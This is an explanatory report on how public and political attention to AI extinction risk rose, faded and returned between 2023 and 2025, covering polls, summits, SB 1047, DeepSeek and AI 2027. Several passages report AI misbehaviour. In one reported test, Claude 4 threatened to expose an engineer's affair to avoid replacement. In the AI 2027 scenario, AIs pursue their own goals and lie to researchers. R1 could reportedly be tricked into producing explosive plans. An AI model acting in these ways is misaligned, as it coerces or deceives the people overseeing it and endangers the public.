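| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

(Significance here allows for the large number of tests, which would otherwise produce some apparent effects by chance.)

The headlines made extinction seem more possible but did not consistently make people less worried about present harms. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

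The fall of 0.42 in the second study is the only result that favours the critics, but it narrowly missed significance, and the larger third study found no sign of it. The third study was not an exact repeat, since it had no British participants and had everyone rate every kind of harm. Still, a real distraction effect should have appeared more than once. The finding of no distraction also doesn't look like wishful thinking by people who fear extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, by a writer who does fear it, objects to Hoes's dismissive reference to "sci-fi doom" when announcing the finding.

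However, the experiments measured people's concern after they had read only a few headlines, while the critics were mostly talking about attention, especially from institutions. People can worry about bias and extinction at once, but ministers have to choose what goes on an agenda. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulation unsettled.

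The Bletchley summit is the clearest case of extinction risk crowding out other concerns at an institution. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects close to extinction risk, while the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. The British organisers had said beforehand that they did not want to minimise those issues, but that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with them.

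## Why did the attention of 2023 fade during 2024?

The public began to lose interest in extinction risk from AI before the end of 2023. *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't…*, a study of Google data up to late 2023, found that searches for existential risk and for its best-known advocates were falling back towards their usual level after the spring surge. Several popular explanations of the decline rely on events of 2024, so they can't explain how it began.

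### What fell and what did not

Evidence on attention during 2024 is patchy. Searches for the exact phrases "AI risk" and "AI safety" were growing steadily before an odd plateau in June 2025, according to *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June…*. But professionals make many of these searches, so they can grow even while the general public loses interest.

Headlines in the University of Groningen's *AI ethics policy news* show some of what journalists were writing about in the last days of May 2024, a year after the statement on extinction. Google was defending search results that had told people to put glue on pizza. Researchers had found a surge in AI-made misinformation, and the *Wall Street Journal* wrote that the AI revolution was "already losing steam". One story under the heading "Risk" was about people using OpenAI's products for deception. A few days of headlines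 can't establish a trend, but extinction was clearly no longer the main topic.

Concern is easier to follow, because YouGov kept asking Americans how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race.

| Poll | Very or somewhat concerned | People surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | 20,810 |
| November 2023 | 43% | 1,989 |
| March 2024 | 39% | 1,073 |
| December 2024 | 36% | 1,110 |
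| March 2025 | 37% | – |
| June 2025 | 43% | 1,112 |

The ten-point fall is too large to be chance, although most of the changes from one poll to the next are within the margin of error of about four points. Seven of those points had been lost by March 2024. Some of that early drop may come from a change of format, since the April 2023 question was the last of three in a very short poll and the 2024 versions appeared in long surveys about AI.

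Other measures also fell. YouGov (2024) found that 42% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be negative in March 2024, but only 34% did by December. Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the share who thought AI did more harm than good dropped from 40% to 31% in a year. Gallup recruits its panel at random and surveyed 5,835 people, so its survey is probably the best single piece of evidence that people became less worried.

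But although fear of extinction fell along with attention, other worries about AI persisted. In both years of the same Gallup surveys, three quarters of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 77% still had little or no trust in businesses to use it responsibly. The Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that general unease about AI in daily life barely changed either. Nor did people forget the idea that AI could cause extinction, since unprompted mentions of AI in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys at least held steady.

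### Familiar chatbots and a quiet year

Attention may have faded because people got used to chatbots and nothing terrible happened. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), an article from *The Atlantic*, suggests that predictions of doom became less compelling once the shock of ChatGPT wore off and chatbots were still recommending glue as a pizza ingredient. Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (2024) similarly argued that such scenarios looked far-fetched to people who knew the limits and frustrations of the tools they used.

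The timing fits, since this kind of reassurance could have started in 2023 without any particular event. AI use was also rising. YouGov found that 59% of Americans used AI tools at least occasionally by December 2024, up from 51% in March.

Still, familiarity with AI doesn't always reassure people. In the same December poll, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents, though the first group had only about 130 members, so the gap is uncertain. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) gives stronger evidence. It shows the share of Americans who call themselves knowledgeable about AI growing from 64% to 70% between 2024 and 2026, while the share who see more harm than good rose back to 39%. What people found when they tried the tools probably mattered more than whether they had tried them. In 2024 they found useful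 but error-prone tools that did not look ready to take over the world.

### A quarrel inside OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, voted for the dismissal, then joined the great majority of employees in demanding Altman's return. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

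Many reporters assumed that the board had acted out of fear of what OpenAI was building. The board never said so, and the interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, said that it had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. The episode was bad for safety advocates whichever explanation people believed. People who thought the dismissal was about safety saw a board that could not explain itself and nearly destroyed a company worth tens of billions of dollars, while everyone else saw a fight over control. The crisis does not seem to have frightened more people, since YouGov's November poll, taken on its fourth day, found 43%, slightly below the April figure.

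The crisis also damaged effective altruism, because two of the directors who had voted against Altman had ties to the movement. The movement was already in trouble because one of its largest donors, Sam Bankman-Fried, had run the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. A jury convicted him of fraud on the second day of the Bletchley summit. That autumn *Politico* also reported that a network with money from Open Philanthropy, a funder close to the movement, was paying the salaries of AI advisers in Congress and federal agencies.

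FTX's collapse is a poor explanation for the decline, because it happened in the same month that ChatGPT came out, before the biggest surge of attention to extinction. A critic in Fast Company Middle East argues that ChatGPT gave effective altruists a chance to regain the respect they had lost because of Bankman-Fried. The reporting on Washington fits the dates better, and it gave journalists a reason to treat warnings as lobbying. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues that coverage of AI risk should tell readers about the role of effective altruism and the related rationality community. I suspect this mattered a good deal to reporters and congressional staff but very little to the people YouGov was polling.

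### Nine days in May

Sutskever left OpenAI on 14 May 2024. Jan Leike, who with Sutskever had led the company's work on controlling future superhuman systems, resigned within hours. Three days later, Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up their team less than a year after promising it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by that point. On 21 May the California Senate passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm from AI. The same day, governments and companies began a two-day summit in Seoul, the successor to the Bletchley summit.

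Dramatic news in May 2024 was not enough to revive attention. Sutskever and Leike had far more expertise than Musk or Hawking, and Leike was reporting something new from inside the leading company, but by the end of the month the headlines were mostly about other things. Axios had declared the argument over on 16 May, after Sutskever's exit and a day before Leike's post. In its account, Altman's opponents had lost, and people who thought slowing AI down would be a crime now controlled the industry's money. Critics who worried about bias and deception had also lost, according to Axios, even though the harms they described had grown.

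Part of the reason is what the two men said. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AI. Leike warned about the dangers of machines smarter than people, but his complaint was mainly about priorities and computing power, and it reached far fewer people than a resignation post did in September 2026. The departures also competed for attention with a chatty new voice assistant that OpenAI had demonstrated the day before Sutskever left. The public could picture the assistant much more easily than the work of the team that had just dissolved.

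The Seoul summit, by contrast, went too smoothly to hold public attention. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety plans, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. Ten countries and the European Union agreed to connect their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced models. Baumgartner and Jones would recognise this as the point when politicians hand the details back to specialists and reporters find less to write about. Yoshua Bengio made a similar shift, from signing open letters in 2023 to chairing a working group on a European code of practice by October 2024, as Bareis and colleagues note. Such work may well reduce risk, but it gets little news coverage.

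The institutes cannot have started the decline, since the first ones were just opening when searches fell. They help explain why official interest stayed fairly high in 2024 without producing much public attention.

### The fight over SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan and keep the ability to shut the model down. The state could have sued them if the model caused a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

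The venture capital firm a16z campaigned against the bill, alongside start-ups and academics who feared that liability would stop companies from releasing models for others to modify. In June 2023 the firm had published an essay arguing that AI would not destroy the world and might save it, because AI is a program that people own and control, like any other. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill, and OpenAI said such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic decided, after winning amendments, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Musk supported it.

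Both chambers of California's legislature passed SB 1047 by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, though smaller ones could be just as dangerous. Techdirt's *2024: AI Panic Flooded the Zone* (2024) presents the veto as part of a backlash against alarmism, but in his veto message Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

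A year-end TechCrunch article, quoted in OODA Loop's *Silicon Valley stifled the AI doom movement in 2024*, concludes that the industry's vision of prosperity from AI "drowned out" the warnings. This describes the political outcome well but explains the fall in attention less well, because the campaign against SB 1047 kept catastrophic risk in the news for months. Voters had not turned against regulation either. Two months after the bill was vetoed, 68% of Americans told YouGov that AI should be more regulated than it was.

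The presidential election then took over the news and changed which AI stories were worth covering. In January a fake recording of President Biden's voice had urged people in New Hampshire not to vote, which gave editors a reason to cover deepfakes for the rest of the year. The New York Review of Books attributed some technology moguls' support for Donald Trump to his party's platform, which attacked regulation of cryptocurrency and promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. Like Covid in 2020, the election probably prolonged a decline that had begun for other reasons. Fear of extinction was still at 37% in March 2025, four months after the vote.

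### Was it a panic?

Some writers think attention faded because there had never been much to worry about. They see 2023 as a "tech panic", like earlier scares about new technologies. An account published by the Genetic Literacy Project describes how such panics usually unfold: a new tool alarms people, they start using it, and they discover that the alarmists exaggerated. The media then lose interest, rarely correct the record, and eventually turn to fears about a newer technology.

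The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt applied the idea to AI in Techdirt's *2023: The Year of AI Panic*. She argues that Kevin Roose's conversation with Bing's chatbot set off a competition for the most frightening headline, which peaked in June with a *TIME* cover that read "The End of Humanity". She traces the panic to about half a billion dollars that effective altruists had given to organisations concerned with existential risk. She forecast a backlash for 2024, and a year later said that the panic had "reached a peak and then fell down".

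She was right in her forecast, and right that the headlines were often absurd and that a small group of donors paid for much of the advocacy. But in her later review, she puts the movement's funding at $1.6 billion. Even if part of the increase comes from a broader count, the organisations had plenty of money in the year the public lost interest, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that money had created the interest.

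"Panic" is also too strong a word for what people were reading. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* argues that existential risk gets most of the attention while other risks are played down. Bruinsma and colleagues found the opposite in Sweden. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* summarises research on AI coverage in general, which finds that most of it follows the industry's lead and is fairly positive.

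Fading interest is very weak evidence about the size of a danger. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity in the next fifty years, spread evenly, expects a 0.2% chance in any single year. An uneventful 2024 is 99.8% likely on that view and 100% likely if there is no danger, so it gives almost no reason to prefer one view over the other. Even someone who gave humanity only a 50% chance of surviving the decade would have put the chance of a quiet year at about 90%.

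Evidence about the technology is more relevant. If progress had stalled in 2024, it would have been reasonable to expect dangerous systems later, but not to rule them out. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, made this argument when a similar mood returned in late 2025. She said in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* that if AI with general human abilities were possible at any time in the next thirty years, a lot of people should be working on it. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* doesn't address arguments like hers. It declares the warnings wrong and discusses only why people make them.

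Downs explains the same decline without assuming that the alarm was false. SB 1047 looks only partly like his third stage, in which people discover what a solution would cost. He expected the cost to discourage the public, but here companies and investors weighed it while most voters kept asking for regulation. His fourth stage, in which some people become bored, fits better because it would explain the early fall in searches, before there was any bill to argue about.

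The two accounts also lead to different predictions. If people had learned that the danger was imaginary, their fear should have stayed low and the alarmists should have moved on. But by June 2025, fear of extinction was back at 43%, and the advocates were still making the same case. Downs also expected a newer issue to draw people away from a fading one. Chinese AI was already available as that issue, since AI executives had begun to call it a greater security threat than AI that escaped human control.

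## Did DeepSeek turn the debate from risk to race?

In January 2025, DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released a model that anyone could download. It was about as good as one of OpenAI's best and had apparently been built for very little money. Executives who thought Chinese AI was a bigger threat than runaway AI now had an example to cite. Within four weeks, the American vice-president had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" at a summit in Paris, and Britain had removed the word "Safety" from the name of its AI institute.

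The American government had changed course before most people had heard of DeepSeek, and polls show no sign that the public became less worried, even though the order of events makes DeepSeek look like the cause.

### Why R1 surprised people

On 20 January, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own paper, says DeepSeek trained an early version on problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, rewarding correct final answers without showing it examples of human reasoning. That version's score on a competition for talented American school pupils rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, says the finished R1 reasons about as well as OpenAI's o1.

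DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept the weights of their best models secret and charged for access.

The $5.6 million figure that made headlines was the cost of training DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek used as the basis for R1, not the cost of R1 itself. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) bases the figure on 2.788 million hours of chip time at $2 an hour. The total leaves out all earlier research and experiments, so comparing it with everything an American company spent on AI was misleading.

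Some people thought DeepSeek had made the number up. One entrepreneur called the company a "state psyop" meant to make American AI unprofitable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's size and the amount of text it was trained on, and estimates about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. The estimate relies on DeepSeek's own description of the model, but it suggests that the claim was plausible and that journalists had read too much into it.

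On Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store (Michigan Public, 2025). Investors worried that AI companies might need far fewer expensive chips, and shares in Nvidia, which makes most of them, fell just under 17%. The company lost $593 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company on Wall Street, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*.

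By then, R1 had been out for a week and the cost figure had been public for a month. The delayed reaction looks like the kind of cascade Kuran and Sunstein describe, in which people respond more to one another's reactions than to new facts.

### The "Sputnik moment"

The day before the crash, Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of a16z, which had fought SB 1047, posted on X that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment". Rampell (2025) explained the parallel in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, published by the same firm. In October 1957 the Soviet Union put a small satellite into orbit. It could do little except beep, but it frightened the American government into an urgent and expensive programme, and twelve years later Americans walked on the Moon. The comparison therefore implied that the United States should build AI faster.

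Malik's *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment* (2025) replied that the Sputnik analogy reveals less about DeepSeek than about "American neuroses". The analogy does fit badly. Sputnik was the first artificial satellite, and the Soviet Union did not publish the plans for its rocket. American companies could use R1 for free, and it matched a model that OpenAI was already selling. A year later, Siegler's *DeepSought* called the episode "more of a hiccup".

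The phrase "Sputnik moment" made a good headline, and it shifted the fear presented to the public from anyone building very powerful AI, as in 2023, to a rival building it first. Presenting AI mainly as a contest that a country or company must win is known as race framing.

### From Miami to Munich

On the day of the crash, President Trump told a meeting of House Republicans near Miami that DeepSeek was a "wake-up call" for American companies, which needed to be "laser-focused on competing to win" (DW, *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says*, 2025). But he also called cheaper AI "a positive", according to Townhall, because companies could spend less and get the same result.

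Two weeks later, about a hundred countries met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, the successor to Bletchley and Seoul. Vice-President JD Vance said in his speech (full text in Roll Call's *Remarks*, 2025) that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that building power plants and chip factories would win the future. He also told governments to be suspicious when a dominant company asks for safety rules, much as critics of OpenAI had been in 2023. Near the end he added that this did not mean all concerns about safety "go out the window".

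Vance never mentioned DeepSeek or China by name. He spent under two minutes of a fifteen-minute speech on "authoritarian regimes", including a warning about cheap technology that may have been aimed at DeepSeek's free app. He gave more time to European regulation, energy and American workers.

The summit's official statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, reads very differently from *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

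| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of "risk" or "risks" | 17 | 1 |
| Uses of "catastrophic" | 1 | 0 |
| Mentions of "issues of control" | 2 | 0 |
| Uses of "race" | 0 | 0 |
| China signed | Yes | Yes |
| United States signed | Yes | No |
| United Kingdom signed | Yes | No |

The Bletchley text is longer than the Paris statement, but less than twice as long. The word "risks" appears once in the Paris statement, where it refers to the integrity of information. Most of the statement is about access to AI, jobs, energy and the environment, so it did not replace risk with race. France had chosen "action" as its theme before R1 came out, and it wanted investment. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that France secured promises of more than €109 billion.

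The two countries refused for nearly opposite reasons. CSIS reports that the Americans disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. The British government thought the statement too weak, and told the BBC that it did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Downing Street denied that it was following Washington, though the timing made people suspicious.

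Three days after the summit, at a security conference in Munich, the British technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute appears to have kept its concern with catastrophic risk, although the new name suggested a retreat from it. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime among the institute's concerns, and excludes bias and freedom of speech. Kyle (2025) then wrote to a parliamentary committee that dangers might also come "from the models themselves" and that Britain must not ignore them.

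So the institute narrowed its work mainly by no longer studying some of AI's present harms. eWeek pointed out that it had originally promised to study all the risks of AI, including social harms. AI Now, a research group critical of the industry, objected to the institute's closer ties with the Ministry of Defence.

### Would this have happened without DeepSeek?

Much of it was under way before R1 appeared:

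- **July 2017:** China announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Two months later, Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would lead the world. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites both as signs of growing talk of an "arms race".
- **October 2022:** The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China.
- **November 2024:** Trump won the presidential election.
- **13 January 2025:** Britain published a plan to use AI for economic growth.
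- **20 January 2025:** Trump took office and repealed Biden's executive order on AI, as he had promised, on the day that DeepSeek released R1.
- **21 January 2025:** Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure.

DeepSeek cannot have caused any of these, and the last three came at least six days before the market crash. Vance would probably have given much the same speech without R1, since he mainly complained about European rules.

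Democrats had also framed AI as a race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes journalists who spoke privately with Biden's senior officials and wrote that every conversation about AI "came back to China". The same administration signed the Bletchley Declaration and ordered companies to report their safety tests, so race framing can exist alongside official concern about risk. The change in early 2025 came from a new government that believed in the race but no longer wanted to talk much about the risks.

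DeepSeek still made a difference, mostly to the publicity. A rivalry that had interested mainly officials and executives now reached the public through an app on their phones and losses in their pension funds. DeepSeek also gave supporters of the new line a recent example to cite. But the practical lesson was open to dispute. Mintz (2025), a law firm's review, reports that lawmakers and companies responded by asking for tighter controls on chip exports and clearer federal standards for AI. In the firm's view, DeepSeek's success called Trump's hands-off approach into question.

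A count of risk and race language in the news before and after January 2025 would be a better test than a few speeches. The available counts stop too early to show whether DeepSeek reversed a trend. The one by Imbrie and colleagues ends in 2020. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* found more references to "AI risks" with no explanation of what they were, but it appeared in 2024.

### Does race framing push out risk?

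Critics have worried about talk of an AI race for years. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) warned that it encourages recklessness, because people who think they are racing treat ethical considerations as obstacles. The argument for racing is that any safety rule takes time to follow, so a rival who ignores it gains. That argument is simple and hard to answer in a short debate.

The argument only works if there is a rival who is trying to win. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls the story of a race for global dominance largely "a fiction", told almost entirely in the West, and says the real race to build human-level AI is among American companies. That seems too strong for the whole rivalry, given China's stated goal for 2030. However, wanting to lead an industry is different from rushing to build superhuman machines, and people often mistake evidence of the first for evidence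 of the second. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if enough Americans insist that it is.

In Paris, at least, talk of a race and enthusiasm for investment did crowd out risk on the main stage. Many of the companies that had promised safety plans in Seoul had written them, according to CSIS, but none presented its plan at the summit, and they showed off products instead. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, welcomed Vance's speech as a "much-needed paradigm shift" (Richards, 2025). Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity".

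Loss of control was no longer on the leaders' agenda, but specialists still discussed it at several of the roughly one hundred side events. Yoshua Bengio attended many of them, about a week after publishing the first International AI Safety Report with more than a hundred contributors.

The public doesn't seem to have followed the leaders either. YouGov's polls show almost no change in Americans' fear of extinction from AI between December 2024 and March 2025, so the decline since 2023 happened before R1 came out. The polls can't show whether people thought about extinction less often during the weeks of DeepSeek headlines, but they show that the new official language did not reassure them.

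### Cheap, open models as a source of danger

DeepSeek could just as well have made people more worried about risk. R1 is an open model, so anyone can download it and nobody can recall it. DeepSeek's own paper states that users could trick R1 into producing dangerous material, such as plans for making explosives, and that its better reasoning could make such plans more practical. It adds that further training could remove the model's protections.

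DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as an OpenAI model from May 2024, and said an additional risk-control system made it much safer. But people who run the weights on their own computers can leave that system out.

R1 could do little that o1 could not, so its capabilities added few new dangers. But OpenAI could watch how people used o1 and cut them off, and nobody could do that with R1 because its weights were open. Open weights do have a safety benefit, though, since independent researchers can examine the model without asking the company's permission.

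R1 also gave an early hint of how competition might make AI harder to oversee. The first version's reasoning was hard to follow because it mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek fixed this by rewarding the model for sticking to one language, but found that this made its performance slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted the loss, but a company that thinks it is in a race has a reason to choose performance over readable reasoning.

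The low cost also matters for regulation. SB 1047 would not have covered V3, because the bill's threshold was $100 million and V3 cost about $5.6 million by DeepSeek's figures. But Kyle told the British institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", which would include R1.

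## What brought concern about advanced AI back in 2025?

Americans grew more afraid of AI again in 2025, while governments were turning their attention to competition. The share who told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race rose by six percentage points between March and late June. That is only just more than chance would usually produce between two such polls, but unprompted mentions of AI in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys had also risen by December.

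A widely read story about an AI catastrophe and a warning about office jobs came out between the two YouGov polls. The year's best-known book about AI extinction and a petition to ban superintelligence came out in the autumn, too late to have caused this rise in concern.

### How large was the return?

General unease about AI had never gone away, so it did not return in 2025. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the share of Americans in each age group who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

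| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

The national figure held steady after 2023, but young adults became much more worried and people aged 50 to 64 became less worried. Pew's question is about daily life, so someone who worries about AI-written homework and someone who worries about extinction give the same answer.

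Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 adults between 23 and 27 October and found that 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, including 20% who thought it very likely.

The wording probably helped produce that majority. The question was about "some point in the future", which could mean next year or thousands of years from now. It also offered no "not sure" option, although 13% had chosen that answer to the previous question, about AI's effect on humanity. The fieldwork also began the day after the petition against superintelligence was widely reported.

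Many people also gave answers that are hard to reconcile. In the same list of predictions, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for people to control, so at least 24% must have rated both as likely. The poll is good evidence that most Americans no longer found the idea of AI destroying humanity absurd, but poor evidence that most of them expected it to happen.

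### A story about 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the next few years. In it, an American company automates coding in early 2027, then has its AI systems do the research. By the end of the year the systems are far more capable than any human. They have developed goals of their own, and researchers catch one lying to them. The company must decide whether to slow down, with China only a few months behind.

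The story has two endings. In one, the company races on and its AI eventually kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the other, the company slows down and humanity survives, though a small committee holds enormous power. Politicians were citing the rivalry with China as a reason to hurry. In the scenario, that rivalry is the main reason people take a fatal risk.

Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website within weeks, according to the AI Futures Project's own review of reactions. Kokotajlo appeared on *Hard Fork*, a *New York Times* technology podcast, and on the show of the conservative commentator Glenn Beck. In May the *Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him for *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Vice-President Vance, who had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in February, later told Douthat that he had read the scenario.

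A video version reached far more people. 80,000 Hours (2025), a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, made it for about $160,000, including staff time. By December it had 8.9 million views, and the average viewer watched 29% of it. The organisation says it doesn't know who the viewers were or whether the video changed anything they did.

Specialists were more critical of the forecast itself. The AI Futures Project thought that superintelligence would take about a hundred years without AI doing the research, and about one year with it. The blogger Steve Newman objected that such a speedup requires nearly every part of the work to go enormously faster. If a tenth of the work still goes at human speed, the whole project can go at most ten times faster.

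The reply was that machines better than the best researchers at everything would leave no such tasks for humans, but that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still be a serious bottleneck. Another critic found that the project's timeline model would predict human-level AI within a few years from almost any starting point, even "a sloth with an abacus". The team admitted that this part of the model was "quick-and-dirty".

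The team didn't expect much public reaction to AI. It forecast that only 4% of Americans would name AI in Gallup's "most important problem" poll in 2027, partly because so few people name even a well-known danger such as climate change, which had just received 1%.

### A warning about jobs

On 28 May 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025). The column described a scenario in which companies first use AI to help their staff, then notice how much they could save by replacing people and stop hiring, and the public notices too late. Amodei suggested that the government might take about 3% of the revenue from AI use and redistribute it.

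Amodei could be accused of advertising, since he had spent that day on stage praising what his products could do. But the column, which was about jobs, also gave readers a stranger reason to worry. Anthropic had released Claude 4 a week earlier and disclosed that, in a test, the model had threatened to expose an engineer's affair when it faced replacement.

Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a popular podcast, took up the subject at once. He told Axios that AI job losses would be a major issue in the 2028 presidential campaign. In October, when Amazon cut 14,000 office jobs, another of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* columns (2025) connected the cuts to AI and called itself a guide to a "job apocalypse".

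People in 2025 were reacting to Amodei's prediction and some corporate announcements, not to mass unemployment. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's own head of economics had found no material rise in American unemployment from AI. Amodei had already softened his message by then, according to *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026). His forecast runs to 2030, so it could still come true.

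### The fight over state laws

That spring, Republicans in the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters wanted to spare companies fifty different sets of rules. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), the ban was the top priority of large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. The White House's technology advisers also backed it.

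On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban on state AI regulation from the bill. The Markup (2025) reports that the Republicans who rebelled said the ban would let deepfakes spread, endanger jobs and violate states' rights. Arkansas's governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, had led 17 Republican governors in a letter against it, as Government Technology reported. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worried about children's safety online. She had agreed with Senator Ted Cruz on a five-year ban with exceptions for certain state laws, but the deal collapsed during the all-night session, according to Inside Privacy. Democrats opposed the ban throughout, and so did the AFL-CIO and the Teamsters, two powerful American labour organisations.

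Senators agreed less than the lopsided vote suggests. Only Thom Tillis voted to keep the ban, and even Cruz voted to remove it once he had lost.

Extinction hardly came up in the fight over the state AI moratorium. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a populist Republican, wrote that "humans are safe for now", but the senators mostly talked about the present. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) quotes Ed Markey, a Democrat, as saying that Congress would not "sell out our kids and local communities" to enrich technology billionaires. The fight turned AI regulation into an ordinary political quarrel, which two years of safety summits had not done. Governors, unions and parents could now take a side without knowing anything about superintelligence. Baumgartner and Jones would expect an issue to attract more attention after a change like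 this.

### A book and a ban

In September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies grow modern AI through training instead of designing it part by part, so nobody can choose its goals. They say an AI far smarter than people would use the world's resources to pursue those goals, and people would die as a side effect. Since nobody would get a second try, they want an international agreement to stop anyone from building such an AI.

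*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached the *New York Times* best-seller list in 2025, although much of its argument had appeared in Yudkowsky's 2023 *TIME* article and the core of it in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014. Bostrom had conceded that many of his points were probably wrong, but the new book expressed no such doubt. Its certainty made it easy to discuss on television but put off reviewers who shared some of the worry.

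The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter of March 2023, released its next big statement on 22 October 2025. The 30-word statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Superintelligence here means AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said it was not a ban in the usual sense and compared it to a requirement for adequate safety measures.

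The signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence* made the news. *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Bannon, Beck, the former head of the US armed forces Mike Mullen, the musician will.i.am, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), Fox, CNBC, CBS, *The Guardian* and the *Washington Post* covered the statement, and more than 15,000 people had signed by the end of the first day. By July 2026 its website showed 71,390 signatures, over twice as many as the pause letter had attracted, including about 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Anyone can sign such a statement, so the total reflects how well the organisers publicised it more than how many people agree.

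A poll released with the statement is a better guide to public opinion. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October, before the statement drew publicity. Three in ten thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% would allow it only once it was proven safe and controllable, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Only 5% wanted no regulation. (Transformer's publisher receives money from the Future of Life Institute.) Most respondents had probably never thought about superhuman AI, but the result suggests the demand for a ban was not unpopular.

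### A different coalition

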